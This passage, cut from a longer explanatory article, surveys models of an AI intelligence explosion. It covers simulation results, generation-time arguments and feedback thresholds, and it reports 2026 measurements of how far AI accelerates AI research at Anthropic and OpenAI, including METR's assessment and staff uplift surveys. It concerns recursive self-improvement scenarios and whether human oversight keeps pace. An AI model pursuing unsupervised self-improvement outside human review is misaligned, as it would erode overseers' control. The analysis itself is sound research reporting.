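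They then listed ways to do better than the brain. A person takes in very little data for the number of connections in the brain, and improving on this might give a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better learning material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100. Multiplied together with a few smaller items, these factors give 10^4 to 10^14. They cut the upper figure to 10^10 in case some gains overlapped, and the two parts together give 10^6 to 10^16.

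No measurement supports the upper end. The largest gain they could find in Epoch AI's data was a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training models to match GPT-2. They called the distance to the limits "a massive remaining uncertainty".

In the simulations, software alone had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate, half of which is attributed to software. Software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of progress in one.

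The first column of figures in the table comes from their simulations. The second comes from a simpler calculation with the same range of initial speed-ups but without the feedback loop or the limits, so the pace never changes.

| Progress compressed | Full simulation | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years into 1 year | 57 per cent | 60 per cent |
| At least 10 years into 1 year | 18 per cent | 17 per cent |
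| At least 3 years into 4 months | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| At least 10 years into 4 months | 12 per cent | 0 per cent |

Over a whole year, the simulations in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows roughly cancel out, so the two headline figures nearly equal the chances of drawing a large enough initial speed-up from the assumed range. The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods, roughly doubling the chance of three years' progress in four months.

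### Garbage in, garbage out

Davidson and Houlden themselves raised the main objection to such models, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". If the inputs are guesses, running thousands of simulations only turns them into a more precise-looking guess. Tadepalli's result has the same problem. He found an explosion in 49 per cent of his draws, but the share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest progress in efficiency and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest.

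Davidson and Houlden replied that they had little confidence in the specific numbers but thought the broad pattern was meaningful. They thought progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. The pattern held in two variants of the model, one of which allowed for the time it takes to retrain AI models and changed the results by only a point or two.

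The other variant let AI take over research gradually. It started earlier, so they raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits a thousand times further away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent. Both variants kept the same range for the eventual speed-up from automation, so neither tests the assumption that most affects the one-year results.

A better defence is that a model can show which guess matters most, as it did for Tadepalli with the rate of efficiency progress. Yudkowsky had accepted in advance that the analysis might show an answer to depend on unknown quantities. A model with poor inputs can establish that if it includes the right quantities and connects them correctly.

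### Feedback between sectors

Davidson and Houlden left out improvements in chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, sectors improve one another's tools, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

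A simplified example with two sectors shows why the connections between them matter. Suppose that each time cumulative research doubles, software efficiency doubles 0.8 times and the number of chips a given budget buys doubles 0.5 times. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration by itself, because that requires more than one doubling. But the amount of AI research depends on efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, so it doubles 1.3 times, which is enough. The example ignores the time needed to build new chip factories.

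Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth reached a singularity, the point at which the equations give an infinite value, within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks if further tasks were automated fast enough.

That condition is hard to meet. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI work on 5 per cent of a sector's tasks raises the sector's output by at most 11 per cent. If tasks are that hard to substitute for one another, those sectors can contribute much to an explosion only if the automated share of their tasks keeps rising.

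*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, but does so for several organisations at once. If they share their improvements, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even when no organisation could do so alone. Yudkowsky would have called this a global explosion, which models of a single laboratory can't represent.

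### The time each cycle takes

Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile to distinguish the size of the gain at each step from the delay between steps. Most later models treat progress as continuous, so they have no such delay. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reintroduced it as the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop.

The usual models make ability, A, grow at a rate proportional to A^m. When AI does all the research, m is 1 + λ − β in Jones's notation, so m is above 1 exactly when r is. If m is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord pointed out that this conclusion depends partly on the choice of formula. If A instead grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, its growth is faster than exponential but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more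 productive as the others share their findings.

The difference is larger when improvements come in steps. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. In continuous time it reaches infinity after one year. If the gains arrive only at the end of each year, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It grows extremely fast but is finite on every date.

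Ord proved that a singularity in this setting requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time, however large the gain per cycle. If the first cycle takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, all of them fit into two years. But if the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand cycles take about seven and a half years, and the total time grows without limit as more are added. When the cycles shorten fast enough, even small and shrinking gains can produce a singularity, as long as the sum of the gains has no upper bound.

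Ord thought it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero, because parts of the process, such as training a model, need some minimum time. He considered it plausible that automation would speed up growth until generation times reached that minimum. Growth would then be exponential at a very high rate and level off as ability approached a ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden allowed for retraining by assuming that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no minimum. At their median, software initially doubles about every 11 days, so this assumption matters from the start.

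Ord's argument weakens the six-year singularity more than the forecast of three years' progress in one, which doesn't depend on anything becoming infinite. Whether growth leads to a singularity may also matter little in practice over short periods. Ord gave the example of a measure of ability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. That pattern would never produce a singularity, but the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year. He also warned that a steady tenfold speed-up, which is neither singular nor faster than exponential, would bring a decade of progress every year.

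He concluded that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the formula, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve. This applies to all the estimates of r. He still counted returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommended considering how the returns were changing and how far generation times could fall. He also suggested requiring laboratories to report their generation times.

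Ord noted that computer scientists had used such equations for an intelligence explosion long before the recent work by economists, beginning with Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Solomonoff's example was almost the same as Yudkowsky's chip designers who run on their own chips. Like the recent models, it describes faster or more numerous thinkers. Ord called these models of an efficiency explosion, and thought nobody had yet modelled growth in intelligence itself. These models leave out the quality of minds, which Yudkowsky thought mattered most.

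### Comparison with the three steps

Modellers have only informally carried out Step One, which turns each participant's position into growth curves. Davidson and Houlden, for example, compared their results with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, and estimated that their model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast.

They also mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt an explosion would produce more than a tenfold gain in algorithms. A simulation can approximate this view with a low r, but not with a nearby limit, because all the assumed limits are at least a million-fold improvement away. Anyone can enter other values on the website, though no one appears to have published a full set of parameters that Yudkowsky or Hanson accepted as representing his view.

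Nobody has built the common model of Step Two, or its table of assumptions, outcomes and conflicting historical facts. The existing models have different parts:

| Model | Partial automation | Improving chips | Limits to software | Several sectors or laboratories | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Yes | Yes | – | Chips and algorithms | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | In one variant | No | Yes | No | In one variant |
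| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Yes | As a possible sector | – | Yes | – |
| Tadepalli | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ord | Discussed | As one kind of loop | Discussed | No | Yes |

A dash means the point is unclear from the published summaries. Cunningham and colleagues still leave to future work a model of research taste and separate sectors for software, hardware and data. Ord's table comes closest to the one Yudkowsky wanted. It lists 17 formulas for the growth of ability, the curve each produces and whether it reaches infinity, but has no column for historical evidence.

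Step Three has advanced least. Davidson and Houlden followed part of it by sampling a range of parameter values instead of relying on a single best guess. But neither they nor Tadepalli reweighted the sampled models by how well each reproduced the past. Both studies used history only to set the ranges, mainly through ratios of two growth rates. Erdil and his co-workers applied Bayes' rule to historical data, but to one field at a time, and none of the combined models appears to have used it.

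A test against history could start each simulated model in 2012 and give less weight to those that fail to reproduce the later records of image classifiers, language models and research staff. The test would need several formulas as well as several values of r, because a formula in which every r above 1 leads to a singularity rules out Ord's alternatives regardless of the data.

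## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Most estimates of the returns to research come from years when people did nearly all of it. By 2026, AI systems were writing code, running experiments and analysing results at the companies that build them, so researchers could begin to observe the feedback from AI to AI research. That September, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, published a paper working out which measurements would show whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

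They avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, although it is in their title. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, explain why in a note for METR. Some people use it whenever AI helps make better AI, some only when that feedback makes growth faster than exponential, and some only for AI that improves itself without people. The paper instead asks about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up while staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

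### The core loop

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent. In the basic model, algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given ability. Capability, C, rises with A and with training compute. The yearly improvement in algorithms, Ȧ, depends on the researchers, on C and on A itself.

A influences its own growth directly, because each advance changes how hard the next one is to find, as in Jones's equation. It also does so through what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and separate loops add up. Acceleration sustains itself if

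(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a proportion. If algorithms get 1 per cent better and the yearly improvement also gets 1 per cent larger, the growth rate stays the same.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithms raises the yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent directly and raises capability by 0.5 per cent. If each extra 1 per cent of capability adds 0.8 per cent to the yearly improvement, the core loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Adding the direct 0.3 gives 0.7, which is below 1, so growth slows. If each 1 per cent of capability added 1.6 per cent instead, the sum would be 1.1, and growth would speed up.

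The sum can include other feedback loops. For example, capable AI earns money, which buys chips and data, which make AI more capable. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026), which describes the company's filing to go public. Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower, and they calibrated only the loop through algorithms.

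### Fifteen per cent against nine

For the calibration, they combined staff, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes that the product of three terms must exceed 1.

The first term is r, the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1 because they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year.

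Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much better algorithms raise capability. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much as doubling training compute.

The remaining term is how much one more point on the index increases research effort. They had almost no evidence for it, so they solved for the value needed to reach the threshold, which is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this model Anthropic would be over the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

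They then estimated the actual gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that is a gain of ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

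The comparison changes with its inputs:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year | 23 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Staff are four times as productive but supply a third of research effort | 15 per cent | 3 per cent |

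The rate of 10 is Ho's best guess for all training software, and 2.1 is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for pre-training. Switching between them changes the conclusion, as it does for most estimates of r.

The estimated gain also has weaknesses. The fourfold figure is for Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues thought fourfold was very likely too high, and noted that research effort rises less than staff productivity because staff are only one of its inputs. But 9 per cent is the average gain per point since early 2025, and they expect that gain to be growing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

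Their paper suggests another way to estimate the missing number, the gain per point. If companies spend their research money efficiently, the gain equals the share of that money spent on running AI, multiplied by a factor for how well a more capable model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. An older study by Epoch AI implies a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would cross the threshold if it spent about half of its research budget on running AI. At 0.15, it could never cross, because it would need to spend slightly more than its whole budget.

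That share appears to be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not state the starting level. This growth also means research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, which lowers r. Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and meant it as a first draft.

### Temporary and partial accelerations

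A loop can exceed the threshold for a while and then weaken, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, total computation falls to 50.5% of its original level. This nearly doubles overall efficiency, but little further gain is possible until the other process improves.

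AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at anything else. It is easy to check whether new code trains a network faster, but hard to judge a new kind of network before training a large one. They think a rapid acceleration in such narrow, checkable skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might find a method that leads to a broad advance.

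An experiment at METR supports the idea of a spurt. Researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly, and compared the cost of the agents' improvements with that of human ones. Human improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, an estimate based on interviews with contributors. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The data on the agents' progress come from a single run.

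Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some algorithms help only at scale raises a further doubt about whether progress could continue on fixed hardware. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then help until A equals T, after which capability stays at T² until somebody builds more computers. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept enlarging their runs. With a fixed supply of computers, they would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university researchers already do.

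### The laboratories' own measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated its AI research work on a scale Epoch AI designed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

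Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. AI led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of it, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish the index regularly, but the August value appears to be the latest.

The index measures how Anthropic divides work between people and AI, so it doesn't directly measure speed. The task model of Aghion and his co-authors gives a rough way to convert that division into a speed-up. If AI could do unlimited work on 26 per cent of research tasks and none on the rest, research output could rise by a factor of at most 1.8 to 2.5, depending on how easily one task can substitute for another. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent of tasks, or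 lower, because people still supervise the 26 per cent.

OpenAI used a different standard. In October 2025 it set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. This meant a system that could carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an expert a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal by its own measurements.

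In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour, counting an agent-workday as eight hours too. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by AI use was spending more than $600 a day on AI at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, though, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

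Its figures on success come closer to testing the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and even these tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. The analysis also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

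Some of OpenAI's evidence comes from work that no benchmark covers. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on a main internal channel. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Planning still accounts for a minimal share of what the agents write.

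### A test for a doubled pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve, contains a more demanding test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in effect since July. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the cause is plausibly automation rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

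METR has since investigated the same question inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October. The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

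Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and the interval extends well above and below that. But the policy also counts an expected doubling, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

The choice of data matters more than the statistical interval. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and adding other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months on that version, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index of released models, which has climbed steadily since 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an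 AI acceleration?* (2026), guessed that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks and that progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's.

METR also included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that these models settle the matter. He argued that a sceptic who looked only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He added that Anthropic's system cards had shortly before reported speed-ups of about 1.5 and 1.7, whereas Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

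A faster rate could have causes other than AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. METR's comparison starts only in October 2025, which removes some of this effect, but a new method of that kind can look the same on a chart as faster research.

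Readers can check little of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains in its opening that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk.

A doubled pace also doesn't establish that acceleration will sustain itself, because AI could double the pace of research once and then speed it up no further. Cotra's extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year, holds only if the acceleration compounds, and that requires a feedback loop above the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

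### Reported and measured uplift

The evidence on uplift, the factor by which AI raises people's output, depends heavily on who measures it and what counts as output. These figures all describe Anthropic:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer, third quarter of 2026 against 2024 | More than 45 times |
| Productivity that users of the best internal model reported, autumn 2026 | About 12 times |
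| Pace of improvement in its models since October 2025 | 1.9 times |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's filing, which also says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The filing doesn't show that 45 times as much code means 45 times as much work gets done, since AI tends to write longer programs and people may now ask for code they would once have done without. The second figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and is double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

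The last two rows can be roughly reconciled. Suppose software used to supply half of the models' yearly improvement and growing computation the other half, roughly as the *Rosetta Stone* study found. If computation contributes as much as before, software must now improve 2.8 times as fast for the total to be 1.9 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, it alone would make software improve about 2.4 times as fast. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, where labour has a weight of a third, making researchers 12 times as productive would multiply research input by 2.3. Each number is rough, so the agreement is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a large gain in each researcher's productivity can become a modest gain for the laboratory.

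If staff productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, and the two are less than 4.5 points apart on Epoch's index, the gain exceeds 15 per cent a point. That would put the loop above the 15 per cent threshold only if the newer reports are accurate and staff productivity is the same as research effort, and neither is likely.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to discount surveys that ask people how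 much AI speeds them up.

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers more recently. At the median, respondents said that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two gains can differ because some of the extra tasks people finish may be minor. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, but the upward trend agrees with Anthropic's reports.

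METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report that February. It thought the sample was too small, and the questions too coarse and poorly framed, for the results to show much about risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Tests of research skill don't rely on self-reports, but they cover less of a researcher's job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports results on CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite another result from the same publication, which compares models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the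 researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time. Models also generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems. These results show which parts of research AI can do, but only a trial in a working laboratory could measure how much it speeds up research overall.

### Friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving AI but expects the process to lose efficiency as it grows. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) he predicted that progress would look, in hindsight, closer to linear than exponential.

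One source of loss is that agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. By his estimate, over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. People also don't necessarily find a model with a lower error more useful. He recalled that automated machine learning caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his work.

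Lambert thought the most important loss came from adding agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents at once and somewhat more from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert compared this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can run in parallel on n workers, the job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast. With p at 90 per cent, 4 agents make it 3.1 times as fast, 40 agents 8.2 times and 400 agents 9.8 times, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. Finally, people decide which projects get billions of dollars of computation, and Lambert doubted that a company would leave this to AI.

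The companies' data support him on supervision. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026), an internal study that Anthropic published in October found that agents' total working hours overtook employees' in March. By August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the people directing them. Yet agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, and setting up and supervising them grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review had become the bottleneck for code, and that Anthropic described this as a case of Amdahl's law.

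But the limit set by Amdahl's law depends on p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, and p rises as AI takes over more of the work that people used to do. If p went from 90 to 99 per cent, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times. Claude-led work rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, which suggests that p is not fixed, though supervised work still uses human time. Whitfill and Cunningham considered bottlenecks in data, computation and experiments, as well as skills that don't carry over, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

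Lambert's forecast of linear progress is also hard to test against an index. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a steady gain of 14 points a year on Epoch's index corresponds to effective compute growing about 8.6-fold each year. Progress is then linear in points but exponential in compute, so both sides can cite the same record as support. A rate that keeps rising, as METR's figures for Anthropic suggest, would be evidence against his forecast on either scale.

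### What the companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues write that estimating the strength of the loop and tracking it over time is arguably the most important empirical exercise in the field. They list what companies could release to make it possible. The table compares the main items with what was public by early November 2026.

| Requested | Public so far |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | Uncertain outside estimates; METR reviewed Anthropic's data |
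| Research staff by role and seniority | Anthropic: staff up more than fivefold since the end of 2024; junior share of technical hires down from 27 to 9 per cent |
| Spending on experiments, by field and over time | OpenAI: number of experiments per researcher; Anthropic: 6 per cent of AI research compute went to safety in one week of July |
| Spending on running AI for research | OpenAI: 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding; Anthropic: list-price value of internal use above staff costs since April |
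| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Outside estimates from company filings |
| Effect of extra staff and extra computation, from randomised trials or surveys of managers | Apparently nothing |
| AI's results on real training problems and its share of technical advances | OpenAI: success rates on researchers' tasks; Anthropic: share of work Claude leads |
| Efficiency of algorithms at several scales | Small academic experiments |
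| Spending on data | Minimal outside estimates |

Most of the published figures give a ratio or a rate of change without the level. The formula needs the share of research money spent on running AI, which can't be worked out from the 100-fold rise at OpenAI. Anthropic's figure is closer, but it values Claude at the prices customers pay rather than at Anthropic's costs. Anthropic reports that this value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. If so, the share of research money spent on running AI has probably changed more in 2026 than any other input to the calibration.

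Some of the requests are easy to meet. A company could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. The answers would be evidence on whether computation limits research, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle from four companies' budgets. A stronger test would extend the randomised trial that Ho and Whitfill proposed, varying each team's AI labour as well as its computation.

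Others have made similar requests. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed metrics such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people, and whether oversight keeps pace with faster research. They argued that existing data, mainly benchmarks, may not reflect automation in practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that access to such information depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. OpenAI has since said that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

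Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report on the grounds that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Yudkowsky's programme did not face this problem when its data were chess ratings and chip prices. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress inside Anthropic and where the company stands against its own threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.
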